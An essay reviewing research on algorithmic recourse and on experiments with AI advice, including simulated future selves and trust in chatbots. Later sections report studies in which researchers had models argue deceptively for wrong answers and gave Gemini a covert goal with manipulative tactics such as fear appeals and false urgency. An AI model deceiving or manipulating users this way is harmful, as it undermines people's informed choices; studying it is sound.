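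A small arithmetic error can reverse the advice a person receives. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) imagine a university that admits students on a weighted sum of their school grades and their score in the SAT, an American admissions test. A rejected student could get in by raising the SAT score by 300 points or the grade average by 0.6. The paper assumes that gaining 0.1 of a grade point is as hard as gaining 10 SAT points, so raising the average by 0.6 should be as hard as gaining 60 SAT points. The paper gives 600 instead, which makes the SAT route look easier. The example is invented, but a real student who followed such advice could spend a year on the harder option.

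### When a pay rise requires a new job

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one in which all the other variables stay constant, but in practice they often change. If the loan applicant can earn £45,000 only by changing jobs, their years in the current job fall to 0, and their new score is 9 + 0 − 3 = 6. To reach 8 in a new job, they would need £55,000, a rise of £25,000. The lender's explanation was correct if the other variables stayed constant, but an applicant who changed jobs because of it would lose two years' standing and be refused again.

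Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address this by treating recourse as a causal problem. They start with equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. An action sets one or more features to new values, the equations give the effects on the rest, and the lender's rule then applies to the result. The best action is the one that takes the least effort among those that win approval once these effects are included.

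Knock-on effects can also help. In the paper's example, a person earns $75,000, has $25,000 in savings, and needs salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. An explanation that holds everything else constant would recommend a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if the person saves 30% of any extra salary, a rise to $85,000 also brings savings to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 raise in the simpler explanation.

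Karimi and colleagues also tested the method on German credit records. For 50 people whom a model had classed as risky, following the recommendations that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort under one type of model and 65% more under another. One of them, a 32-year-old man, would have had to wait six years under the recommendation that ignored causes. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less.

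The savings are only as trustworthy as the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the data. Wachter and colleagues' explanations require no knowledge of causes, so a lender can produce them much more easily. The new job is an even harder case because one action changes two features at once, and Karimi and colleagues left it for later work. A loan adviser would catch the problem by asking the applicant, "Would you have to change jobs to earn that?"

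### People with no recourse

Now suppose the applicant's income can rise by only £5,000 over the next year, they gain one more year in the job, and the default stays on their record. Their best possible score is 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, so they have no recourse for that year.

The lender's formula is transparent, so the applicant can check the arithmetic and see exactly why the answer will be no. Ustun and colleagues make the general point that transparency offers little protection, since even very simple models can leave people without recourse. They show that a linear rule (one that adds up weighted features, like the lender's) gives everyone recourse if people can freely change every feature it uses and it does not put everyone in the same class. If the rule includes a feature that people can't change, some of them may have no way to get approved. Recourse also depends on the cut-off. This applicant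 would have recourse if the lender approved at 7 instead of 8.

Accuracy does not prevent the problem either. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people in the invented records for whom both are yes, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. The most accurate rule refuses all 42, and none of them can change that result, including the 15 who would have repaid.

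To find such people, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of features that a person could reach and check the model's answer for each. If the loan applicant's income could either stay the same or rise by £5,000, and their time in the job could either stay the same or rise by a year, there are four combinations, with scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7. All four are too low, so no change the applicant could make would get the loan approved. The method works for any model, however complicated, because it uses only the model's answers.

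In tests on three public credit datasets, between 0.2% and 31.3% of the people whom a model refused had no recourse. The share varied a lot between models. On one dataset of home-equity loans, two types of model were about equally accurate, but one left 31.3% of refused applicants without recourse and the other 22.3%. A lender that compared models for recourse could therefore leave fewer applicants without it, with little or no loss of accuracy.

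The same study found that weaker methods often make recourse look possible when it is not, which Kothari and colleagues call the "illusion of feasibility". For one model, 22.2% of refused applicants had no recourse, but a method that enforced only simple limits, such as allowing some features only to increase, appeared to find recourse for about 99%. For another model, a popular tool for generating counterfactual explanations gave impossible recommendations to 42.1% of refused applicants. These people would have received false and discouraging advice about how to get a loan.

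Checking real applicants one at a time can still miss people who have not applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look instead for whole groups in which nobody has recourse. One such group is everyone who has at least one default and cannot get above £35,000 or three years in the job. Twice their income adds at most 7 to their score, their years add at most 3, and their defaults take off at least 3, so nobody in the group can score above 7. Approval requires at least 8, so none of them can be approved. The researchers' program searches for the largest groups for which it can find a proof of this kind.

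They compared this with the usual approach on the home-equity data, using 155 groups that shared fixed characteristics such as age. Checking only the people in the existing records suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the true figure was 54.2%.

Lawless and colleagues studied a public scoring system from Pennsylvania that uses 37 features to predict whether an offender will reoffend. A score under 5 counts as low risk. They allowed everything except age and gender to vary, including the whole criminal record, and still found two groups that could never score as low-risk. They give men aged 21 to 25 as an example of the kind of group the method finds. A man of 24 will eventually be too old for that group, but a judge will probably sentence him before then.

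A yes-or-no test treats a person with a tiny chance of success the same as a person who could succeed easily. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) replaces it with the probability that a person's actions will lead to the desired result. If the loan applicant had a one-in-ten chance of a £15,000 rise from their present employer and no other way to reach 8, that probability would be 0.1. When there are too many possible actions to list, the method estimates the probability from a random sample, which leaves some uncertainty. If 300 random attempts all fail, for instance, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance of success is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

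Each of these results applies to a particular model and a particular list of what people can change. Kothari and colleagues include only limits that apply to everybody, so their figures will often understate the difficulties of real applicants, who also have constraints such as rent, children and health problems. The researchers also trained most of these models themselves on public data, so the percentages do not show how many people real lenders shut out. Institutions should sometimes want a refusal that the person cannot reverse, for example to stop a spammer from getting past a filter by rewording the message.

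### Recourse and long-term plans

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse matters even to people who never use it. They borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who observed that people value friendship partly because a friend would still help them if things went wrong. A friend who helps only when it is convenient may give the same help today but is worth much less. On their account, recourse similarly lets people get a bad decision reversed now and know that they could do so in many other situations that may never arise.

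This knowledge makes long-term planning reasonable. A person may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan threatens all the rest. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study from New Jersey in which 42% of people whose driving licences the state had suspended said they lost their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another. People who expect such losses at any moment have little reason to make elaborate plans. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also argue from human dignity, which many philosophers ground in the ability to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life.

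They conclude that recourse is a fundamental good in societies like ours. Their argument values it mostly for the agency and trust it supports, although the conclusion is sometimes taken to mean that recourse is good in itself. A formal right to an appeal that takes two years and requires a solicitor would support neither agency nor trust, so by their standard the applicant would not really have recourse.

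Ji calls the recourse literature a major advance but objects that it takes the applicant's target for granted. The mathematics supports this objection. The desired answer, +1, is an input to Ustun and colleagues' problem, so no solution can include a change of target.

The cost function raises a related difficulty that seems at least as serious. Suppose the loan is for a house, and the feasible action with the lowest cost is to take a job at £55,000 in another city. The method treats the new job as a cost of getting the house. But the job could easily change the applicant more than the house would, and after a year they may no longer want to live where the house is. The recommended action can therefore be a big decision in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, even though the method lists it as one instruction among others.

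This does not make recourse less valuable. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano include the ability to select goals in what recourse protects, and they are surely right that people rarely adopt a goal seriously when they have no way to reach it. A student who could never get a loan for art school may stop thinking about art school. Recourse helps keep that goal open to the student, though it doesn't help the student judge whether the goal is a good one.

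### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also help cause the outcomes that later appear to confirm it. Suppose a law school has 200 equally able students, of whom 80% would finish the course with extra tutoring and 60% without it. By accident, the school's software predicts an 80% chance of finishing for half of the students and a 60% chance for the other half. The school has only 100 tutoring places and gives them to the students with the better forecasts, reasoning that these students will benefit most.

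Three years later, 80 students in the first half and 60 in the second have finished, exactly as forecast. If the program had swapped the two halves at the start, its forecast would still have been exactly right. The school could not find an error by examining its records, because they contain the effects of its own decision. It would have to assign some of the tutoring places at random to discover that the two halves were alike at the start.

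Forecasts can also turn out wrong because people act on them. A school that gave tutoring to the students with the worst forecasts might find that they did much better than predicted, and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were useless. It is therefore hard to judge a forecast by whether it came true without knowing what people did because of it.

Lending has a version of this problem in which the forecast is never properly tested, because, as Kothari and colleagues point out, lenders learn about repayment only from the people they approve. In their invented example, a lender that followed the most accurate rule would receive no further records from people over 60 who had applied before. It would never learn whether such people had become better borrowers, and they could not produce the evidence that would change its decisions. Kothari and colleagues connect this to the estimated 26 million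 Americans who are "credit invisible". A lender could get the missing evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, though it would probably lose some money.

A personal forecast may work similarly. Suppose a student hears that they have an 80% chance of success in law and 40% in art, and so spends the summer reading case law instead of drawing. By September, their chances in the two fields may well differ as much as the forecast said. The student would then have good evidence that the forecast was right, but could not know how a summer of drawing would have changed their chances.

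### An adviser with a very small influence

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated this kind of feedback between a person and an AI adviser to find out whether an intent-aligned system could still leave people with fewer options. Intent-aligned systems do what people intend, and many researchers regard building them as the main aim of AI safety.

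In their first simulation, a person chooses at random among four options 10,000 times while an AI watches. The first option always pays 1, the second pays 4 a quarter of the time, the third pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth pays 100 one time in a hundred, so all four pay 1 on average. After each choice, the AI moves its estimate of that option's value a tenth of the way towards the latest payment. It still ranked the first option highest 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%.

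This happens because the estimates are noisy. When the rare payment of 100 arrives, the estimate for that option jumps from near zero to about 10, and it takes about 22 more tries to fall back below 1. So at any moment the AI rates one option highest, more because of recent luck than because of the options themselves.

The next simulation removes the AI and lets the person's values for the four options drift at random, as they might through contact with friends, news and work. The person still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that is given the initial values. At each step, it suggests the option it rates best and slightly raises that option's value to the person. The AI's influence is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but by the end of the run the person chooses the same option almost every time.

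A rough calculation shows how such a small push can matter. Random influences that move a value up or down by 1 at each step mostly cancel out, and after 10,000 steps they have typically moved it by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A push of 0.005 that always goes the same way adds up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps. In the simulation, the push also goes to whichever option is ahead, so a lead that began by chance tends to grow.

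The AI in this model tells no lies and has no aims of its own. The model therefore shows that a person's options can narrow without false information, which is relevant to Ji's claim that accurate advice can weaken choice. The implications for manipulation are less clear, because the nudge is only a number, which could stand for good reasons or for flattery.

All four options also remain open at the end of the simulation, but the person has stopped wanting three of them. They receive more total reward than they did without the AI because they now value the remaining option so highly. This would count as a success in a survey of user satisfaction. Ji and Sunstein would probably disagree about whether it is one, and the simulation cannot settle that.

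Some of the assumptions make the result fairly easy to obtain. The nudge always raises the value of whatever the AI suggests, and the person never grows bored or suspicious. Nobody else gives advice. The options also start out equally good, so the person has no reason to resist. An AI that saw only the person's starting values and never updated them still narrowed the choices, though less severely.

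### Penalising lost options

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should penalise actions that reduce a person's options. In their scheme, each goal open to a person has a value based on how much it would contribute to their well-being and how able they are to achieve it. The person's agency is the sum of these values. When an action lowers the value of a goal, the system multiplies the remaining value by a penalty factor, ζ. It then chooses the action with the highest total of expected human approval and penalised agency.

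For example, suppose law and art are each worth 5 to the student, for a total of 10. A strong recommendation would raise law to 8 and lower art to 3. The plain sum rises to 11, so a system that used only the sum would recommend law. With ζ set at 0.3, the remaining 3 for art counts as 0.9, and the total falls to 8.9. The system would then recommend law only if the expected value of the student's approval exceeded the 1.1 lost.

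However, the formula does not penalise the complete loss of an option, which is the case Mitelut and colleagues wanted to prevent. If the recommendation raised law to 12 and reduced art to zero, the penalty factor would multiply zero, and the total would be 12 whatever the value of ζ. Penalising the size of the fall, instead of what is left afterwards, would fix this.

They simulated only a simpler rule, not the penalty itself. The rule stops the AI from moving any option's value beyond a set limit, and they describe the result, that more options survive, as trivial. They also concede that working out how advice affects everybody's future goals would take enormous computation, and suggest starting by checking advice against a list of basic human rights. Such a list is unlikely to help with law or art, since recommending either violates nobody's rights.

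The simulation shows that a truthful adviser with a tiny, steady influence can narrow what a person chooses, given enough steps. In the rough calculation above, though, after 400 steps the random influences have typically moved a value by 20 and the nudge by only 2. If the influence were that small, a student who exchanges a few hundred messages with a chatbot about one career choice might notice no effect. The actual influence could be much larger, and it could also fade between conversations or shrink when a friend disagrees. Researchers can find out only by giving people advice and measuring what they do with it.

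## Experiments on personal advice and simulated future selves

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether chatbots influence people's lives. The researchers had people talk to a chatbot and asked them some weeks later what they had done about it. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The 2,302 participants were adults who broadly resembled the UK population. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their own situation. Most then discussed a problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that hundreds of millions of people used at the time. A randomly chosen ninth talked to it about a hobby instead.

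Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the rate by about 16 percentage points. These figures are self-reported. Participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and someone who tried one suggestion out of five could presumably have said yes.

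### Serious problems and serious advice

To see whether people were more cautious about serious matters, Luettgau and colleagues had a language model estimate how consequential the main piece of advice in each conversation was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes and very high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no clear link between the stakes and how often people followed the advice. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, which was the lowest rate for any level of severity.

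The researchers infer that people rely on AI no less when more is at risk, so they want developers to build in safeguards. But participants mostly brought fairly low-stakes issues, so "high stakes" here means high compared with the other conversations. Advice to complain formally about a manager might well count as high-stakes, and probably few participants faced decisions such as whether to emigrate. It is also reasonable to follow serious advice as readily as minor advice if it is just as good.

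There is some evidence that AI gives good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of advising people, and showed them replies to posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters, who did not know who or what had written each reply, ranked answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the forum's highest-voted answers, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. However, they judged only how the advice read, and nobody checked what happened to people who took it. Good advice about getting up earlier is also easier to recognise than good advice about law and art, because the person asking has already decided on the aim.

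The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues measured one outcome for participants, a well-being score that combined questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so the personal advice had no lasting benefit or harm compared with a casual chat. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice may simply have been more willing to make changes in their lives.

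Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either would have fared with a friend's advice or with none. A separate program screened GPT-4o's messages and replaced any that looked harmful, a safeguard ordinary users would not have had. Only about 0.09% of the messages potentially contained harmful advice, so few needed replacing.

### Chatbots that know the user

For half of the people who discussed a personal problem, the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These people also reported slightly better well-being at the follow-up than the other half, though no better than the hobby group. The effect on following advice is small, but a chatbot that stores a year of someone's conversations has much more information than a questionnaire provides, and Luettgau and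 colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

The obvious next step is to let the chatbot get to know people over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a study in which 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For one group, the model received summaries of its earlier conversations with the person. For another, it received a profile drawn from a long survey the person had filled in beforehand. For the third, it started afresh every day.

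After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice than the group with the ordinary model, the opposite of the effect in the UK trial. The model with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off, perhaps by making it sound presumptuous. Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups over the five days, and the group with survey profiles partly caught up. Familiarity with the chatbot seems to have mattered at least as much as the information it had about the person. The studies also measured different things, since Akbulut and colleagues asked about advice straight after each conversation, while the UK researchers asked weeks later what people had done.

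The participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking for advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert. After five days, those who had used the ordinary model or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking other people than at the start. Comfort did not fall in the group with survey profiles. At the end, this group was significantly more comfortable asking experts than the ordinary model's users were, while the difference for friends was not quite significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of facts feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this explanation.

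This is some of the most direct experimental evidence for Ji's sixth premise, that AI displaces the people who help others test their aims, but it is rather thin. A person can feel less comfortable asking an aunt for advice and still ask her. All three groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether comfort would have fallen without one, for instance because five days of thinking about difficult relationships made people warier of each other.

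### Reflecting with a chatbot or on a form

A better test of Ji's fourth premise, that AI turns half-formed wishes into plans too soon, would compare a chatbot with another way of thinking the decision through. Soh and colleagues ran such a trial. Young adults spent four days working on a career goal, either by talking to GPT-4o or by writing answers to nearly the same questions on an online form. If the premise is right, the GPT-4o group should have ended up more settled in their aims.

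In the larger of the trial's two studies, they ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than the people who used the form. A month later, they were also exploring a wider range of careers. These differences were all small. To find out what had happened in the conversations, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, classified all 17,930 messages using language models that they had first checked against human coders.

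The form asked for each decision once and accepted any answer, whereas the chatbot would ask again after a person had answered. In one exchange, a participant wanted to combine two ways of finding a better-paid job. The chatbot said this made sense, then asked which one they would realistically try first. They picked one, without much conviction. The people who received the most of these demands reported the most doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The demands may have caused the doubt, but people who are already wavering also give a chatbot more to follow up on.

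The chatbot in this study was instructed to ask gently challenging questions and not to approve of everything automatically. It raised a doubt of its own in about 1% of its messages and offered praise or reassurance in about half. A good careers adviser would probably have asked hard questions more often. The study found no link between the praise and people's outcomes.

These results are evidence against the idea that any conversation with a chatbot will make a person settle on their aims too early. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed this chatbot to ask questions, while a general-purpose one will readily draft the application. The people who used the form also may not have done better. The trial treated commitment to a career plan as a good outcome, but some doubt would be an improvement for a student who wants to be a lawyer because a teacher once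 said they argue well.

Studies that measure progress towards a goal have the same limitation. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 517 employed adults each set three career goals for the coming month. Those who used an AI coach made more progress than people without support, but not significantly more than people who answered written questions. One of the written exercises asked people whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. Someone who dropped a goal at that point might have benefited more than someone who achieved it.

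### Conversations with an older self

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment closest to the choice between law and art. It let people talk to simulations of themselves 30 years older. The 192 participants, recruited in the United States and aged 18 to 28, each named a decision they expected to face within a year, described two options (A and B), and said which they leaned toward. About 80% of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving somewhere new, and one participant was choosing between law school and starting a family.

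The participants answered questions about the career, family, finances and philosophy of life they hoped to have in 30 years. They also uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. One AI program aged the face, a second animated it and a third cloned the voice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote memories for an older self who had taken one of the options, and used them to answer the participant's spoken questions in character. Someone considering medicine might talk to an older version of themselves in a lab coat, with a clinic in the background.

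There were five groups. The control group of 37 people thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to continue. Two groups met a single avatar, which had taken either option A or option B, and a fourth met both. The fifth group met both and a third avatar, which had taken an option C that the system had invented. For someone choosing between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching, option C might be to become a professor of bioengineering. The avatar conversations lasted at least seven minutes in total.

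Afterwards, the participants again said which option they preferred. Poonsiriwong and colleagues published the p-values in this table. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the avatars had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Avatars | People | Change of preference | With avatars | Control group | p-value |
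|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | To A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | To B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | To A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | 40 | To C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The groups are small, so these percentages describe very few people. The 34.2% is 13 of 38 people, compared with 4 of 37 in the control group. The 20.0% is 8 of 40, compared with 1 of 37.

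The published p-values for these two results appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers expected. The more usual two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.026 and 0.030. Both are below 0.05, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues made many comparisons, and a few would probably produce p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The results for single avatars are weaker. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them significant in their abstract, although neither p-value meets the significance threshold. The percentages correspond to 7 of 38 people against 3 of 37 for option A, and about 6 of 39 against 2 of 37 for option B. Even one-sided tests on those numbers give p-values of about 0.17 and 0.15, well above the published ones.

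The share of the control group that moved to option B is also reported inconsistently, as 5.3% in one comparison and 2.7% in another. The higher figure is probably an error, because the lower one is one person out of 37 and fits the total of four people who changed their minds. This experiment gives little evidence that a single avatar pulls people towards its own option, although it may well do so, as one would expect of a persuasive advocate.

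A different control group would have helped more than extra precision. Participants in the actual control group could click through as soon as they liked, while everyone else spent at least seven minutes discussing the decision, so some of the additional changes of mind could come from spending longer on the question or talking about it aloud. An hour with a careers adviser or seven minutes with an ordinary chatbot might have changed just as many minds.

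### Every older self is happy

Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the avatars to help people picture the best realistic version of each path, without claiming to know which was better. They describe the avatars as simulations rather than prophecies. The aim is defensible, but it limits what a person can learn from the conversation. The student choosing between law and art would meet a contented lawyer and a contented artist. Both would be glad of their choice, so Pettigrew's objection to choosing whatever one will be glad to have chosen would apply.

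The avatars are also a poor substitute for real painters, who have lived through the bad years. The artist avatar's account of an artist's life is only a language model's guess, based partly on the student's own hopes and delivered in the student's voice. The conversation could still prompt useful questions, such as whether a contented life as a lawyer sounds appealing at all. But the student may mistake it for evidence about art school.

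People who met two avatars were more likely to change their preference than people who met none. Of the 13 who met two avatars and changed their preference, eight moved to option A and five to option B, so the pair did not push everyone in the same direction. These changes might reflect healthy reconsideration, but they might equally show that preferences about such decisions are easy to disturb temporarily. The experiment ended the same day and did not track what participants did afterward. People who changed their preference also reported weaker intentions to act on it, which suggests that many of them had not really decided.

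Poonsiriwong and colleagues also measured people's sense of agency, meaning how much control they felt they had over their actions. It rose slightly among people who met only the option B avatar, but the changes did not differ significantly between the five groups. Most groups had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Even a larger study could not have detected an illusion of opting with this measure, because people under that illusion feel that they are choosing and would be expected to score high, as would people who really are in control.

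### Where the third option came from

Poonsiriwong and colleagues regard option C as the most striking result and conclude that AI can expand human choice. Their conclusion has some merit, because a person torn between medicine and engineering may never have considered teaching either of them. The suggestion was also not arbitrary, since the system built it from goals the person had typed in.

The comparison with the control group provides little evidence about whether people needed the system to choose a third option. Nobody suggested one to the control group, so it is unsurprising that only one of them chose something else. A friend who asked "have you thought about teaching?" might have had the same effect as the system.

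The suggestion also came in an unusually persuasive form. Participants had probably been thinking about A and B for months, but they had known about option C for only a few minutes and had heard about it only from a simulated, successful older version of themselves. The system had picked C from a great many possibilities, and whoever runs such a system controls how it picks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a careers service could make futures at its partner employers the most vivid, and they note that users might still feel they had chosen freely.

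So the third option could both widen a person's choice and steer it. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some people option C as a single line of text, others the contented avatar, and others an avatar that also talks about its regrets. If the line of text influenced people as much as the contented avatar did, they were probably responding to the idea, but if only the contented avatar influenced them, they were responding to how the system presented it. It would also help to know what people did next. A student who goes to see two professors about their work has gained an option, while one who drops medicine and engineering that evening may only have changed direction.

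### Advice that fits what people already want

People can follow advice without being influenced by it. If the student had already decided to ask for a deferred place when the chatbot recommended it, the student followed its advice but would have done the same without it. The UK trial counts such a person among the 75.6%.

In an experiment with real money, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this happens. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. Participants found the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot's advice,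 £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and these differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that the chatbot made no difference compared with deciding alone was weak, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, its suggestions averaged about £37, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested. The model had apparently adapted its advice to what each person seemed willing to give. Such advice is easy to follow and changes little, which could help explain why chatbots are so popular as advisers but have little visible effect on what people do.

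Not all AI advice repeats what people already think, however. People in the UK trial were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) shows influence more clearly, because the researchers varied the advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees to choose an imaginary pension portfolio, then showed each of them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. People shifted towards whichever one they received. Those who revised their portfolios typically made about half the recommended change, and also made changes unrelated to the advice, so they were combining it with their own judgement. Two leading models had produced substantially different recommendations from identical information, so in real life the amount of risk a person takes could depend on which app they open.

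### Following advice and understanding it

People who change their minds after consulting a chatbot may have been convinced by its reasons or may simply have deferred to it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday moral dilemmas that tried to distinguish the two. In the first, participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but found AI advice just as persuasive. In the second, the model's persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy participants judged it.

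In the third study, the model gave good reasons, patently absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Absurd reasons seemed to make people less likely to adopt the advice, so they were paying some attention. But good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough.

Following advice without knowing the reasons for it is sensible when choosing a restaurant, but for a consequential decision it can leave people unable to tell when they should think again. A student who chooses law because a chatbot explained that solicitors earn high salaries can reconsider if salaries fall, or if money turns out to matter less to them than they thought. A student who was given only the recommendation has no stated reason to check against new circumstances. However, the finding may not carry over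 to careers, and some participants who received no reasons may have thought of good ones themselves.

The share of people who follow advice is therefore a poor measure of their agency. One student might follow a chatbot's advice to spend the summer in a studio, and come back knowing much more about whether they want to be an artist. Another might follow its advice to accept the law offer and never think about art again. Both would report in a follow-up survey that they took the advice. Rejecting advice is no better a sign of independence, since people also reject good advice out of habit or pride.

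A more revealing experiment would give people sound advice for a stated reason, wait until they had adopted it, and then tell some of them that the reason no longer held. For example, if the law school halved its bursary, a student who had accepted its offer because of the money should at least reconsider the other offer. A student who didn't might have other good reasons for choosing law, and the researchers could ask what they were.

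## Experiments on false, manipulative and flattering advice

In most experiments on personal advice, the chatbot gave sensible suggestions. Other researchers have deliberately given people bad advice to see whether they notice and how sure they feel afterwards. Their work covers false content and manipulation, two of the familiar harms that Ji separates from the illusion of opting. It also covers flattery, which can mislead people even when nothing in it is untrue and nobody has a hidden aim.

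### Wrong answers about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Some participants could consult the model and others worked alone, but all of them could answer "I don't know".

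Across five experiments with 3,132 people, access to the model almost entirely stopped people from declining to answer. In the first, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, people working alone were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average. People with the model were right 10% of the time but rated theirs at 75.9.

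The refusals could explain some of this gap, since people who say they don't know presumably report little confidence. But people working alone declined only 17% of the questions in that experiment, so even if they reported zero confidence every time they declined, their confidence would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they answered.

When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, while their confidence hardly fell.

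Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the model was almost always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Chatbots are usually good at film trivia, and newer models often got the same questions right when the researchers tested them, so it was reasonable to trust the model. The fall in correct answers is more worrying, because it means that some people gave up an answer they would have got right alone.

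When a student choosing a career wonders whether they would like a lawyer's work, "I don't know" is often the right answer and a good reason to find out. The film experiments suggest that a fluent reply can keep people from answering "I don't know", at least on questions of fact. Nobody has shown the same effect for questions about oneself, where people have more knowledge of their own to weigh against the reply.

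### Learning whom to trust

People usually learn which advisers to trust by seeing how their advice turns out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with chatbots. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. For some participants the model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one every time.

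In one of the four experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question that the person had answered correctly and felt very sure about, and the model always argued against their answer. When the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had been wrong in all four. When the researchers had not revealed the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without feedback, there was therefore no sign that giving bad advice four times had made the model less persuasive.

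After receiving feedback in the first experiment, people who had used the consistently wrong model could tell that it was often wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on career or financial advice may come late, and that outcomes depend on many things besides the advice. A student who followed a chatbot's bad advice to study law might be miserable at 27 and blame the firm, the economy or themselves. By then they may have asked the same chatbot about other major decisions, such as housing, pensions or marriage. The experiments without feedback are probably the better guide to decisions of this kind.

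### A chatbot with a hidden goal

In manipulation, unlike error, the adviser or whoever runs it is trying to bring about a particular result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind, separate from the company's five-day study of personalised advice. The 10,101 participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or India, and each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

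About a third of the participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a covert goal and told to use specific manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another third talked to Gemini with the same sort of covert goal, but the researchers did not tell it to use the cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest turned over cards that also favoured one side, instead of talking to a model.

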